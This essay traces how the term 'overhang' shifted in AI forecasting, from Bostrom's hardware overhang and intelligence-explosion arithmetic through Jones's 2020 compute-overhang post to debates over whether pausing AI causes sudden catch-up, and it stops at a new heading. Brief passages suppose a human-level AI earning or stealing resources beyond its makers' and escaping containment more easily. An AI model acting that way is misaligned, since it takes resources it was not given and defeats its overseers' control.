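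This was a good prediction about knowledge. Developers were training language models on much of the public web well before anyone seriously described the models as human-level, so no system could already read capably when it first got access to the internet. Later writers use *data overhang* to refer to other material. The objection is weaker for hardware, since the machines that a project needs for training can run many copies afterwards.

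Others in the thread defended the original idea. One suggested that a program below human level might be unable to read at all, so the ability to use the library would arrive suddenly. But the same person recognized that something other than the overhang would then have to explain the sudden ability. Another suggestion was that a human-level AI could earn or steal more resources than its makers had. That would help "9 men in a basement" much more than a government project that can already buy what it wants.

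A third reply changed the argument slightly. Computers already have enormous speed and memory, so if developers improve the quality of an AI's thinking until it matches a person's, the AI will immediately be ahead of people overall. This seems to be the most convincing reply, since it doesn't depend on anything having gone unused. However, it describes a lead that the AI has from the start, which isn't really an overhang.

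### How long could the growth last?

Bostrom's mathematics shows what an overhang could add. Suppose an AI does all the work of improving itself, and its optimization power equals its intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance is a constant, *k*, then

d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*k*, which gives *I* = *A*e<sup>*t*/*k*</sup>

where *A* is the starting level. Intelligence doubles every *k* × ln 2, or about 0.69*k*. If *k* is ten months, it doubles about every seven months. If spare machines cut *k* to one month, it doubles every three weeks. Bostrom thinks that in some scenarios the doubling time could be mere seconds, for instance if the AI were exploiting an overhang of hardware or content. Growth would be slower if the AI had to wait for new computers.

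But a stock of spare machines eventually runs out, and *k* would then go back up. A participant in the reading group made much the same point, calling the hardware and content overhangs "one-off events". For rapid growth to continue, the AI would need to be making most of its own improvements by then. Bostrom calls the point where it starts doing so the *crossover*.

The group's organiser thought reaching the crossover would be hard, and used Google as an example. If Google made its search engine 10 percent faster and its employees spent 0.5 percent of their working hours searching, it would save 0.05 percent of their time, and its next improvement would come only 1.0005 times as fast. A human-level AI could help with far more than searching, but a few hundred copies might still contribute less than all the engineers, chipmakers and outside researchers the project relies on. A few million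 copies would probably contribute more. The size of the overhang could therefore determine whether the AI gets a single burst of growth or passes the crossover.

The organiser also checked whether extra effort usually speeds up a technology, since Bostrom expects a promising AI to attract a lot of money and talent. Government funding for renewable energy rose steeply around 1980, but progress was often close to linear on the measures the organiser found. Another participant replied that early money may go into young technologies that take years to produce results, and that the cost of sequencing a human genome fell sharply after funding increased. These two examples are too few to show whether extra effort usually speeds up progress.

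### Would an overhang make AI more dangerous?

In a later chapter, Bostrom considers whether people should welcome faster computers. He expects rapid hardware progress to make an overhang more likely, because programmers would have less time with machines of any given power before better ones replaced them. They would then be less likely to find the right program while the hardware was barely good enough.

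Bostrom thinks an overhang could increase the danger in several ways. It would leave little warning, as any fast takeoff does. Keeping an AI away from other computers would be a less effective way to contain it, because it would need fewer of them. Small projects could also compete more easily with large ones. If running a human-level AI took $10 billion worth of machines, a handful of companies and governments could do it, but at $10 million, thousands could. He thinks this might be bad if large projects are more likely to work out how to control a superintelligence and to have acceptable goals for it.

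On the other hand, a faster takeoff makes it more likely that one project will end up in charge of the world. Bostrom thought this might be worth some extra risk if the alternative was disastrous conflict among several powers. He tentatively concluded that faster hardware progress is undesirable, though he doubted that anybody could do much about it. That conclusion gives weight to future generations. If only people alive now count, he thought faster progress seemed desirable, because they would be more likely to live to benefit from superintelligence.

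### Nine spare copies or a million?

One participant in *Superintelligence 6* wrote that an AI might have a hardware overhang of "1, 10, or 100" inside the computer where its developers first switch it on. Another didn't see where this came from and asked whether the term meant the speed-up that money could buy, which seemed different from the usage they knew.

The first participant agreed that it was different and defined overhang as the number of extra copies of a program that a computer can run. If YouTube just barely runs acceptably on a computer with one old 80486 processor, a computer with ten of those processors can run ten copies at once, so it has an overhang of nine.

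The participant then applied this to an imagined AI in 2030:

1. The AI runs on $100 million worth of rented hardware. If ten copies fit and all of them still perform acceptably, the overhang is nine.
2. A large government finds $100 billion to rent or build more of the same hardware. That is a thousand times as much money, so the overhang grows by a factor of 1,000.
3. Engineers rewrite the AI's inefficient early code. The participant estimated that this often makes a program 1,000 times as fast.

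Multiplying the last two steps gives a factor of a million, which the participant thought an AI's developers could reach within two years, even if the AI never improved itself. That increase would turn ten copies into ten million.

The first step only requires somebody to start the spare copies, the second requires government money, and the third requires engineering work. The first is closest to the ordinary meaning of an overhang, while the third is what later writers call an *algorithmic overhang*. A participant elsewhere in the thread also used "hardware overhang" for something like the third. They thought a new algorithm would probably have a large overhang because programmers take years to learn to use a new kind of chip fully, and cited the eight years developers had spent learning the PlayStation 3's processor.

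The third step is the weakest. When asked why nobody would have improved the code before the AI reached human level, the participant said that programmers usually try to get a result first and worry about speed later. The participant had seen database queries go from impossibly slow to a few seconds, but made "no guarantees". They also conceded that the gain might be much smaller if the AI combined several older programs that people had already spent years improving.

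The other person also objected that an AI with no overhang might still have none after the hardware needed to run it fell by a factor of a thousand. That's true if the AI originally needed a million times more hardware than anyone has, because it would still need a thousand times more than anyone has. But if the available hardware already runs one copy acceptably, as in the 2030 example, the same reduction leaves room for 999 more.

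### AI Impacts' definition

AI Impacts published a standard definition in July 2018 on a short reference page, *Hardware overhang*. The page uses the term for a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software. If the owners of that hardware switch it to AI, there will probably be many powerful AI systems as soon as there is one, which "might amplify the impact" of human-level AI.

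AI Impacts contrasts this with software that arrives before the hardware to run it is cheap. People might then build the first powerful AI while it's still very expensive, and it would remain rare for a time. Shulman and Sandberg discussed a similar case, in which they expected hardware to be the limit, but they were mainly predicting how suddenly an intelligence explosion would begin. AI Impacts describes only how common the first AIs would be.

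Unlike Bostrom's, AI Impacts' definition leaves out recalcitrance, self-improvement and the speed of each copy, so someone could accept it without believing in an intelligence explosion. But it includes all the hardware that people could divert, whoever owns it and whatever they use it for now, whereas Bostrom mostly discusses what one project could buy or rent.

Suppose, for example, that one copy of an AI needs 1,000 chips. The company that built it owns 10,000 chips and could afford a total of 1 million at today's prices, and there are 20 million suitable chips in the world.

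| Whose version | Hardware it covers | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| The participant in *Superintelligence 6*, before adding money | The company's own machines | 10, so the overhang is nine |
| Bostrom | What the company can buy or rent | 1,000, or perhaps 100 at ten times the speed |
| AI Impacts | Everything its owners could divert | Up to 20,000 |

The last figure is an upper limit. Banks, film studios and weather services use many of those chips, and if they gave up only 5 percent of the total, there would be room for 1,000 copies. AI Impacts treats the switch to AI as conditional but doesn't discuss what would persuade the owners to make it. Bostrom's point about investors bidding up the price is part of the answer, since they would pay for chips until another copy was no longer worth the cost.

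The two cases that AI Impacts describes also leave a gap between them. It defines an overhang by whether the hardware exists, but the alternative depends on whether the hardware is cheap. In the example, if renting a chip costs $2 an hour, each copy costs about $17.5 million a year to run. There are enough chips for 20,000 copies, so the example fits the definition of an overhang. But few people would run a copy at that price, so powerful AI might stay rare, as in the alternative. People could reasonably disagree about whether this is an overhang.

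### How good would the copies be?

Neither definition requires the AIs to be more intelligent than the first one. AI Impacts refers to "powerful" systems without saying how powerful, or whether they can do more than a few kinds of work. A million copies of an excellent translation program, for example, would change the translation business but wouldn't start an intelligence explosion.

Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. A *speed* superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many minds that together far outperform any existing group. A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Extra copies of an AI add to collective intelligence, and faster machines add to speed. He expects copies to work together better than people do, since they can share one goal and exchange what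 they've learned by swapping files.

But Bostrom thinks there may be problems that no number of ordinary minds could solve, particularly those whose parts are so interdependent that nobody can check one step at a time. His example is a great novel, which an office building full of mediocre writers might never produce.

Speed also has limits. A participant in the reading group pointed out that some important problems, such as finding the best schedule for a large set of tasks, probably take exponentially more time as they grow. If each extra task doubles the work, a thousand times the computing power lets an AI schedule only about ten more tasks. The participant acknowledged that programs for such problems had done well in practice, so this growth may limit an AI less than the theory suggests.

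Bostrom thought that more computing power might also improve the quality of an AI's thinking, but he called this case "less straightforward". He added in an endnote that the line between speed and quality is blurred for AIs that don't imitate the brain. He didn't explain how a project would use the computing power for a thousand copies to make one better mind instead.

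## How did the term come to mean room to scale up training?

One way to turn spare computing power into a single better mind is to train a larger model. When Bostrom wrote in 2014, it was hard to predict how much better the larger model would be. By 2020 researchers could partly predict this before paying for the training, and writers on AI risk began to use "overhang" to mean the money and chips that could go into a much bigger training run.

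### What the scaling laws predicted

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They used 22 million to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They scored each model by its *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen.

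The loss fell smoothly as the models, the data and the compute grew. If a developer divides the compute well between a bigger model and more text, the relation is roughly

loss = (*k* / *C*)<sup>0.05</sup>

where *C* is the training compute and *k* is a constant that depends on how the researchers split the text into tokens. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 0.89, and a thousand times the compute multiplies it by 0.71. These are modest gains for the money, but the pattern held while compute grew by a factor of about 100 million. The number of layers and other details of a model's design made little difference.

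Shulman and Sandberg had imagined hardware accumulating while researchers looked for a missing idea. The scaling laws suggested that researchers already had a method that could turn more hardware into better predictions. Anyone who believed this would expect progress to be limited mainly by budgets and the opinions of the people who set them.

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, was a large test of the idea, with 117 times as many parameters as its predecessor, GPT-2. The essayist Gwern (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, had expected the gains from size to be shrinking by then, but GPT-3's loss fell about as far as the curves forecast. It could also learn a new task, such as unscrambling anagrams, from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to.

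Gwern calculated that another thousandfold increase in compute would cut the loss from about 1.73 to about 1.24, if the curve continued. He said he didn't know what new abilities that would bring, and knew of nobody who did. This is a serious gap in the argument for an overhang, because the scaling laws predict how well a model will guess the next token, but someone worried about a sudden jump needs to know what the model will be able to do.

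### Jones's arithmetic

Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher, made the best-known case for an overhang of this kind in a LessWrong post of 27 July 2020, *Are we in an AI overhang?* He began with another user's remark that recent developments at least reduced the chance of a hardware overhang. Jones worried that the world was already in an overhang.

By Jones's definition, an overhang exists when people have been able to build transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) for quite some time, but haven't because nobody has realised it's possible. Once somebody does, the result is much more capable than everyone expected. In Sandberg's version the missing piece was an algorithm, while in Jones's it's the knowledge that existing algorithms are good enough. Jones thought GPT-3 might have just supplied that knowledge, and that it would trigger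 projects 100 times larger at companies like Google and Facebook, "with timelines measured in months".

Jones put the cost of GPT-3 at $5 million for compute and perhaps $10 million for staff. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital expenditure (buildings and equipment). He rounded their combined spending to $100 billion a year, so a $1 billion model would take about 1 percent of it. He pointed out that Waymo, a self-driving car company, was raising $2 billion at a time for a technology that was much further from market.

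He also estimated that GPT-3 had used about 500 chips for a year, equal to about 1 percent of what Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, sold to data centres in a quarter. The other rows of this table simply multiply his figures:

| Training run | Cost at GPT-3's prices | Chips, each used for a year | Equivalent in Nvidia's data-centre sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | $5 million | 500 | 1% of a quarter |
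| 100 times larger | $500 million | 50,000 | One quarter |
| 1,000 times larger | $5 billion | 500,000 | Ten quarters |

On Jones's own figures, the world seems to have had enough money for the largest training runs but few spare chips. He acknowledged that several companies attempting a 100-fold increase at once could use up the chip supply, and that manufacturers would struggle to expand production within months.

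Cheaper computing could close some of the gap. Jones calculated that the chips behind the $5 million estimate cost about $1,000 for a *petaflop/s-day*, which is a day's work at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Nvidia's gaming cards could in theory do the same work for $25, which is 40 times cheaper. Jones thought nobody was likely to reach that limit, since otherwise somebody would probably have built GPT-3 much sooner. His estimate of $1 billion for a model 1,000 times larger requires computing to be only about five times cheaper than in the table.

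Among the other things that might get in the way, he took these most seriously:

- Connecting 500,000 chips so that they work on one model is much harder than connecting 500. He thought engineers could probably design around this, though perhaps not within months.
- GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, and with the simplest design, doubling that quadruples the cost.
- The scaling laws themselves might stop holding.

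He worried less about data and running costs. A model 1,000 times larger might need 10 trillion tokens of text, but he estimated that the world's 130 million books alone contain more words than that. Running the model might cost $2 per page, compared with about a fifth of a cent for GPT-3, but that is still cheap compared with a human writer.

Jones estimated that the technology industry's existing spending could support a further increase of 100 to 1,000 times very soon. If the resulting model was obviously better than people at a wide range of jobs, he thought investors might eventually pay for another thousandfold increase, to $1 trillion per model. He compared that sum to the share of the American economy that went into the Apollo programme. If the model wasn't that good, he expected progress to fall back to the pace at which chips get cheaper, and people could relax.

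By Jones's definition, there would have been no overhang in 2020 if the $1 billion model had turned out to be a very good search engine. The spare money would have existed, but nobody could have built transformative AI. So to establish that an overhang of his kind exists, someone has to predict what the bigger model could do as well as count dollars and chips.

### Why hadn't Google done it already?

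The commenters objected almost at once that if a much larger model was such an obvious investment, Google should have built one, perhaps in secret. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design that GPT-3 uses, and Google had far more money than OpenAI.

Gwern replied that Google's AI groups didn't believe in scaling the way some people at OpenAI did. In his account, Google Brain cared about products it could release soon, and DeepMind, Google's other AI laboratory, expected to build intelligence piece by piece, with the brain as a guide. OpenAI had less money and had made a start-up's bet that simple methods would keep improving with size. Its rivals could copy it fairly easily, but they lacked "the courage of their convictions". He made the same point about overhang in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, writing that the hardware overhang meant the limiting factor was "less hardware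 than human".

One commenter suggested, less dramatically, that Google might have little use for GPT-3, which probably cost much more to run than the program that suggested words in Gmail and might not be much more useful. Another suspected that AI still depended on specific breakthroughs, so companies weren't scaling up because they couldn't yet do it profitably. Both commenters accepted that the money existed but doubted that spending it would have achieved much.

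The most technical objection was that GPT-3 might have nearly exhausted the scaling laws. Jones understood from the research that the trend would break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, though he admitted he might be misunderstanding something. GPT-3 had used about 3,640, so a run 100 times larger would use about 36 times that limit. Gwern answered that the estimate was very vague and that progress could slow anywhere between 10,000 and 1 million petaflop/s-days. At the top of that range, a run 100 times larger would still fit, but one 1,000 times larger wouldn't. He thought the real limit was probably higher still, because GPT-3 took in twice as much text at a time as the models behind the estimate.

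Some readers were uneasy about the post. One said it was in effect a persuasive essay on why other groups should compete with OpenAI, which this reader considered more altruistic than most. Jones replied that technology executives could easily work out that a competitor had something they lacked. The commenter thought having the idea was only a small part of it, noting that carmakers could have decided to switch to electric cars at any time in the previous fifteen years.

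The older meaning also turned up in the comments. One commenter thought the world had been in an overhang since ordinary people could first afford personal computers, because even a weak computer should be able to run an AI that could then improve itself. Another replied that this might be true of the most efficient possible algorithm, but nobody knew whether or when researchers would find it, whereas scaling up existing algorithms by a few orders of magnitude seemed feasible. The first commenter was using "overhang" for computing power that a better algorithm could exploit, and the second for room to scale up existing algorithms.

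Gwern tried to connect the two senses by arguing that, since training a neural network takes far more computing than running it, whoever can train a human-level one must also have the hardware to run many copies. If he's right, using up a compute overhang on a giant training run would create a hardware overhang of the older sort.

### Was Jones right?

Jones was wrong about the timing. Gwern noted that by 26 October 2020, five months after GPT-3, nobody had released an ordinary language model even a tenth of its size. Nine months after the post, a commenter asked Jones whether he had changed his mind, since no publicly known project had come close to using 100 times GPT-3's compute.

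Jones answered that he now found his post "pretty 'shrill'" and regretted not making more concrete predictions. He still saw a substantial chance that somebody would reveal a model 10 times larger within 18 months, but thought a model 100 times larger very unlikely. He said he had wrongly treated his own reaction to GPT-3 as typical. He had dropped everything to move into AI safety, and he knew nobody else who had. He still believed that AI projects could have vastly larger budgets, but persuading the people who controlled those budgets was much harder than he had thought. He added that he was "not unhappy about this".

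Opinion did change. About two years after GPT-3, Gwern wrote that Google Brain and DeepMind had both moved a long way towards scaling. A writer on another LessWrong page, *Just pivot to AI the secret is out*, described the scaling hypothesis as a secret that lasted, despite public proof, until OpenAI's ChatGPT arrived in late 2022.

Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimates that the compute cost of a final training run grew about 3.2-fold a year between 2009 and 2022, though the true cost of any one system could be several times higher or lower. At that rate, a 100-fold increase takes four years and a 1,000-fold increase takes six. If a run cost $5 million in 2020, one would cost about $500 million in 2024 and $5 billion in 2026. This is only an extrapolation, but it shows how unusual it would have been for companies to make the jump within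 months.

By 2026, Jones's $1 billion was small compared with what the companies were spending. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, published by Tom's Hardware that year, reported the four companies' planned capital expenditure, which averages about $180 billion each. That is nine times the $20 billion that Jones had counted for each of his three companies. The total also covers data centres that run finished models for customers, and some spending that has little to do with AI, so it doesn't give the cost of any one training run.

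So companies did become as willing to spend as Jones thought possible. It is less clear whether this confirms that there was an overhang in 2020. Over six years, companies can earn new money and manufacturers can build new chips, so much of what the companies spent in 2026 wasn't sitting unused when Jones wrote. A jump to a $1 billion model by early 2021 would have been much better evidence.

### An attempt to settle the definition

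Zach Stein-Perlman's *Taboo “compute overhang”*, posted on 1 March 2023, responded to this kind of confusion. When he asked friends what "hardware overhang" meant, the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He thought this concept wasn't useful because whether there is "enough" depends on which methods one has in mind. With arbitrarily good methods, people could train a human-level AI on very little hardware. He also thought that forecasters should care about how much hardware a laboratory is using and how much it could use if it wanted to, rather than the total in the world. AI Impacts' definition, by contrast, counts hardware that other people own.

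If the field had to agree on one meaning, Stein-Perlman preferred something close to Jones's, in which the size of a compute overhang depends on how much larger developers could quickly make the largest training runs. Unlike Jones's definition, his doesn't mention transformative AI, so a company that could train a model 100 times larger next month has an overhang even if the larger model would be disappointing. This makes it much easier to check whether an overhang exists, but he didn't define "quickly", and the answer for 2020 would be very different for six months than for six years.

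A situation can be an overhang under the 2010 definition but not under Stein-Perlman's. Suppose that in 2030 a company uses all 100,000 of its chips in its largest training run, and the next run can't be much bigger because chip factories have sold their output for years ahead. The 2030 run produces the first human-level AI. Each copy needs 100 chips, so the company can start 1,000 copies on the day training ends. This would be a hardware overhang in Shulman and Sandberg's sense, but not a compute overhang in Stein-Perlman's, because the largest run can't quickly grow.

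Suppose instead that the company's largest run uses only 1,000 of its 100,000 chips, and that running a single copy of a human-level AI would take 200,000 chips. The company could immediately make its next run 100 times larger, so the compute overhang is large. But even with the software, it couldn't run one human-level AI, so it has no hardware overhang. Someone who heard only that there was "an overhang in 2030" wouldn't know whether to prepare for a thousand new AIs or for one model much better than the last.

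A reader objected that the proposed definition had little to do with whether takeoff would be hard or soft, the question that had led Bostrom to discuss overhang, and suggested two terms. A *pre-AGI* compute overhang would exist to the degree that somebody might find an algorithm good enough for AGI before developers had scaled training up to the largest size they could quickly reach. This could happen because current methods already suffice, as Jones feared, or because researchers are a few discoverable insights away. A *post-AGI* compute overhang would be the gap between the intelligence of the first AGI and that of a better design that AI-assisted researchers could soon produce with the same compute.

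The suggestion also keeps part of the answer that Stein-Perlman had dismissed. Nobody can say exactly how many insights are missing, but we can still ask how likely it is that a few easy ones would let somebody build AGI with much less compute than today's largest runs use. Stein-Perlman agreed that the two concepts seemed useful in some contexts.

People kept using the older meaning too. The commenter on the AI Impacts blog who compared the chips for training and running GPT-4 thought the mismatch between them was much of what people mean by "overhang". A reply accepted that people had used the word this way but said this seemed less common recently, citing Stein-Perlman's post. LessWrong's wiki lists his post and Jones's on its *Computing Overhang* page, but the page's definition is about better algorithms and matches neither post.

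## How did a compute overhang become an argument against pausing AI?

If developers can't start larger training runs while chips keep getting better and more plentiful, the gap between the runs they do and the runs they could otherwise do will grow. Stein-Perlman thought "compute overhang" should mean roughly this gap, if it had to mean one thing. By 2023 people were citing the overhang as a reason not to pause AI development, because they expected a pause to end in a sudden jump.

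In December 2023 Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts set out the reasoning, which he went on to question:

1. A policy bans all progress in AI capabilities, everywhere in the world, for five years.
2. Manufacturers go on improving their hardware during the ban.
3. The ban ends completely.
4. Developers immediately train new systems with far more compute than they could have used before, and AI improves extremely fast until it is back on its old trend.

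Suppose, to use invented numbers, that better chips and bigger budgets let developers triple the largest training run every year. Without a ban, they would train models with 3, 9, 27, 81 and then 243 times today's compute, and have about a year to study each one. With a five-year ban, they would study today's model for five years and then go straight to 243 times, reaching the same model at the same time. Heninger worried that safety researchers would have less time to work with the strongest models, and that the public would have less time to get used to each new level of ability.

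Sandberg and Bostrom used the idea of unused hardware mainly to predict how sudden a takeoff would be, and Bostrom tentatively concluded that faster progress in chips was undesirable. Opponents of a pause also think unused hardware is dangerous, but they conclude that developers should use chips as they arrive, so that progress stays gradual.

### OpenAI's reason for starting early

OpenAI gave a version of this argument in February 2023 in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was for AGI to arrive soon and for the takeoff after it to be slow. They thought an early arrival was more likely to bring "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang", and that a slow takeoff would leave more time to solve the safety problem by experiment. They also thought companies and governments would find it easier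 to coordinate if AGI came early.

The argument suited OpenAI's plan to release a series of increasingly powerful systems and learn from how people used them. OpenAI also reported that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. But it said in the same statement that the leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast the compute for new models grows. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared promises of future caution to ExxonMobil promising to do whatever environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat.

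In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. At the hypothetical rate above, the largest possible run grows only about 1.7 times in six months, much less than the jumps between successive GPT models. So the overhang argument was fairly weak against the pause the letter asked for, and much stronger against one lasting years.

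The letter's critics had other objections too. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), looked back on the letter as a mistake and an example of overreach. *We're Not Ready* (2023) warned that badly designed rules could lead the people most concerned about the risks to drop out of AI development while less concerned people raced ahead.

### When would developers catch up?

Stein-Perlman disagreed with Altman in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), calling it "far too strong" to say that slowing AI would be bad for safety because of a compute overhang. He argued that a limit on training compute leads to faster progress later only if the limit ends suddenly or developers find a way around it, and only if they can then largely catch up with where they would have been.

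He described two extremes for how developers might catch up. They might return immediately to the old curve, as in the example above, or they might only resume growth at the old rate. In the second case, the first model after the five-year ban would use 3 times today's compute, and the model using 243 times today's compute would come five years late. He thought the actual outcome would be somewhere between the two, but didn't know where.

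One way to judge whether developers could catch up after a pause is to ask how good a model built in 2018 with GPT-4's compute would have been. If it would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, compute is what matters and developers can catch up. If it would have been much worse, part of the progress came from what people learned along the way. Stein-Perlman expected a laboratory to do better on a run of 10<sup>28</sup> operations if it had done one of 10<sup>27</sup> a year earlier. AI companies also earn money from each model, use it to attract investors and researchers, and collect data from its users. They would lose some of these benefits in a pause, so he considered full catch-up even less realistic.

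Even a partial catch-up can be abrupt. Suppose that when the ban ends, developers jump to 27 times today's compute and then triple it every year. They reach the 243-fold model in the seventh year instead of the fifth, but safety researchers lose the chance to study the 3-fold and 9-fold models. Whether that's a good trade depends on what researchers can do with the two extra years and how much they would have learned from the missing models.

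Stein-Perlman thought time was more valuable when models are close to being dangerous and researchers can see more clearly what they're dealing with. This is a reason to avoid an early pause that leads to a rush later. But it also seems to support a pause that begins once the models are strong, if the rules can hold at that point.

A limit could expire, a government could repeal it, a court could strike it down, or a rival country's progress could frighten politicians into dropping it. Stein-Perlman advised planning for the end from the start, such as by setting a ceiling that rises gradually. In the example, a ceiling that rose tenfold each year after the ban would let developers catch up in about four and a half years, with intermediate models to study along the way.

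### Have other technologies caught up after a halt?

Heninger looked for earlier cases like this in the 135 entries of the Performance Curve Database, most of which record a technology's cost and production over time, and in 21 AI Impacts case studies of sudden progress. In total he examined several hundred graphs.

He looked for a clear trend, followed by a pause and then rapid growth back to the trend. When he found something similar, he checked whether an outside event had caused the pause and whether better inputs, such as engines or chips, had caused the recovery. He also thought of technologies that governments had banned and later fully allowed again.

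| Case | Why progress stopped or slowed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Land speed records | Second World War | Little progress from 1939 to 1963, then two very fast years |
| Optical cables | The next design needed three changes at once | Rapid growth back to the old trend |
| Particle accelerators | Old designs had reached diminishing returns | Rapid growth with each new design |
| Alcohol in the United States | Prohibition, 1920–1933 | Lower consumption than before the ban |

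Land speed records are the closest match to an overhang. While car makers and drivers were occupied with World War II, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers couldn't easily get one until after 1958, and a jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963. But the new records didn't quite reach the old trend, and progress soon stopped again. Heninger noted that few people spend much money on such cars, and that somebody might have fitted a jet engine sooner if the technology had been more important.

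The graph for optical cables has almost exactly the shape the overhang argument predicts, but the pause, like those for accelerators, came from a technical difficulty. Neither case is much evidence of what happens when a government forbids progress and then allows it.

For alcohol, he couldn't find comparable costs from before and after Prohibition. People drank less after Prohibition than before it, though one might expect them to have drunk more if better factory methods had suddenly made alcohol cheaper. This is weak evidence against a sudden price drop, since drinking habits may also have changed in those thirteen years.

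Heninger answered "No" to the question in his title. He still thought an overhang after an AI pause was plausible, but not the most likely outcome. He expected AI progress to resume at about the same rate as before or more slowly, if governments ended the pause at all.

He suggested that bans rarely end as cleanly as the argument requires. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. A conference the next year replaced the halt with strict guidelines, and the rules are still stricter than before the halt. A ban also discourages investors and students. Money might return quickly once the ban ends, but skilled people would take longer.

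He also pointed to nuclear power, whose costs fell in the 1960s and rose after regulation tightened. Its supporters think looser rules might make reactors ten times cheaper to build, which would bring costs back to 1960s levels. They don't expect costs to fall further, to where the old trend would have taken them by now, which is what the overhang argument would predict.

A reader of the AI Impacts study on LessWrong suggested the Washington Naval Treaty as a better historical match. The great powers agreed to limit their battleships, and after the treaty lapsed in 1936 the United States built an enormous fleet. Heninger checked naval tonnage figures and found an overhang-like pattern for the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the other great powers. A naval blogger then convinced him that some of the figures were off by a factor of about ten. Another participant pointed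 out that the United States built so many aircraft carriers because it was at war.

The absence of good examples in several hundred graphs is some evidence against an overhang, but it is weaker than it might seem because governments rarely stop an important technology and then allow it again. Heninger didn't count how many of the pauses he saw had an outside cause, so it's hard to tell how often an overhang could have appeared and didn't.

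### Is AI different because it depends on compute?

A reader of the AI Impacts blog suggested why the other cases might be misleading. Many technologies progress slowly because research on them is slow, so nothing useful accumulates if researchers stop. In AI, the bottleneck may be compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone is training large models.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) offers some support for this. It measures AI systems by their *time horizon*, the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long a skilled person would take. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with training compute along a roughly straight line within each of two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The line was about the same for both families, although their algorithms differ. Developers who suddenly had much more compute should therefore expect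 much longer time horizons.

The same work estimates that a year of improvement in algorithms has the same effect as multiplying compute by about 3.5. A ban on all capabilities research would stop much of that improvement, and the new chips couldn't immediately make up for the lost progress. A ban only on large training runs might let better algorithms accumulate along with the chips, so a narrow ban could leave a larger overhang than a broad one.

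### Could a pause cover chips too?

The argument assumes that chips keep improving while training stops. Stein-Perlman noted that it doesn't apply to policies that slow AI by making compute more expensive. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) describes the very specific supply chain for AI chips as a significant source of leverage for restraining AI. A government that can stop a company from using its chips for training might also be able to limit chip production.

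A pause might slow chip production even if no rule limited it. AI is one of the largest markets for GPUs and the only one for TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips, so Heninger expected a pause to slow progress in both. By contrast, jet engine makers would hardly be affected if people stopped building very fast cars. If a pause cut annual growth in the example from 3 times to 1.5 times, the largest possible run after five years would be about 8 times larger than today's, instead of 243 times.

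How far chip demand would fall depends on what the pause forbids. A company that can't train larger models can still sell access to the ones it has, and may need more chips every year to do it. A ban on training alone might therefore do little to slow chip production.

In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was in talks with the United Arab Emirates and other investors to raise up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips, which gave OpenAI's critics reason to ask where it stood on compute overhang. *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely, quoted the sentence about overhang from OpenAI's statement of a year earlier. That sentence is missing from some copies of the statement, including one from OpenAI's own website. Lovely predicted that Altman wouldn't raise the full sum, but calculated that even 1 percent of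 it would nearly double a year's spending on chip-making equipment.

Like Shulman and Sandberg, Lovely expected a slower takeoff if hardware was the limit. More chip factories would loosen that limit, and cheaper compute would speed up AI progress without helping anyone understand AI better. A blunter passage in the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the article, *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety*, called Altman's chip plan inconsistent with pushing forward "because of the risks of allowing there to be an overhang".

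Lovely's criticism seems right about the takeoff after the first AGI, which was the subject of Altman's 2023 statement. By then, the extra chips could run more copies of the AGI or train its successors, however promptly OpenAI had used them beforehand. Altman could have answered that OpenAI would train on the new chips as soon as they arrived, leaving no unused compute that would let a later developer scale up suddenly. That would be a fair reply if a compute overhang only concerns the size of training runs. Lovely wrote that if Altman had changed his mind about overhangs, it would be great to hear it from him.

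### Halting AI for decades

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposed a halt that could last for decades. They work at Yudkowsky's old organisation, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and monitor those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. The limit would be strict, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

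The proposal addresses several steps of the overhang argument. The halt has no fixed end date and would last until people can develop superintelligence safely. The coalition would restrict research on better algorithms, because a given amount of compute produces a more capable model every year. It would also find existing chips, move them into monitored facilities and track new ones as factories make them.

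Tracking chips doesn't limit their number, so a large stock could still build up under supervision. If the agreement collapsed, the countries holding those chips could use them. Scher and colleagues treat the spread of hardware as a reason to act soon because they think it would make an agreement harder to monitor. OpenAI had argued almost the reverse, that the growth of hardware was a reason to keep building AI.

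### From "overhang" to "dry tinder"

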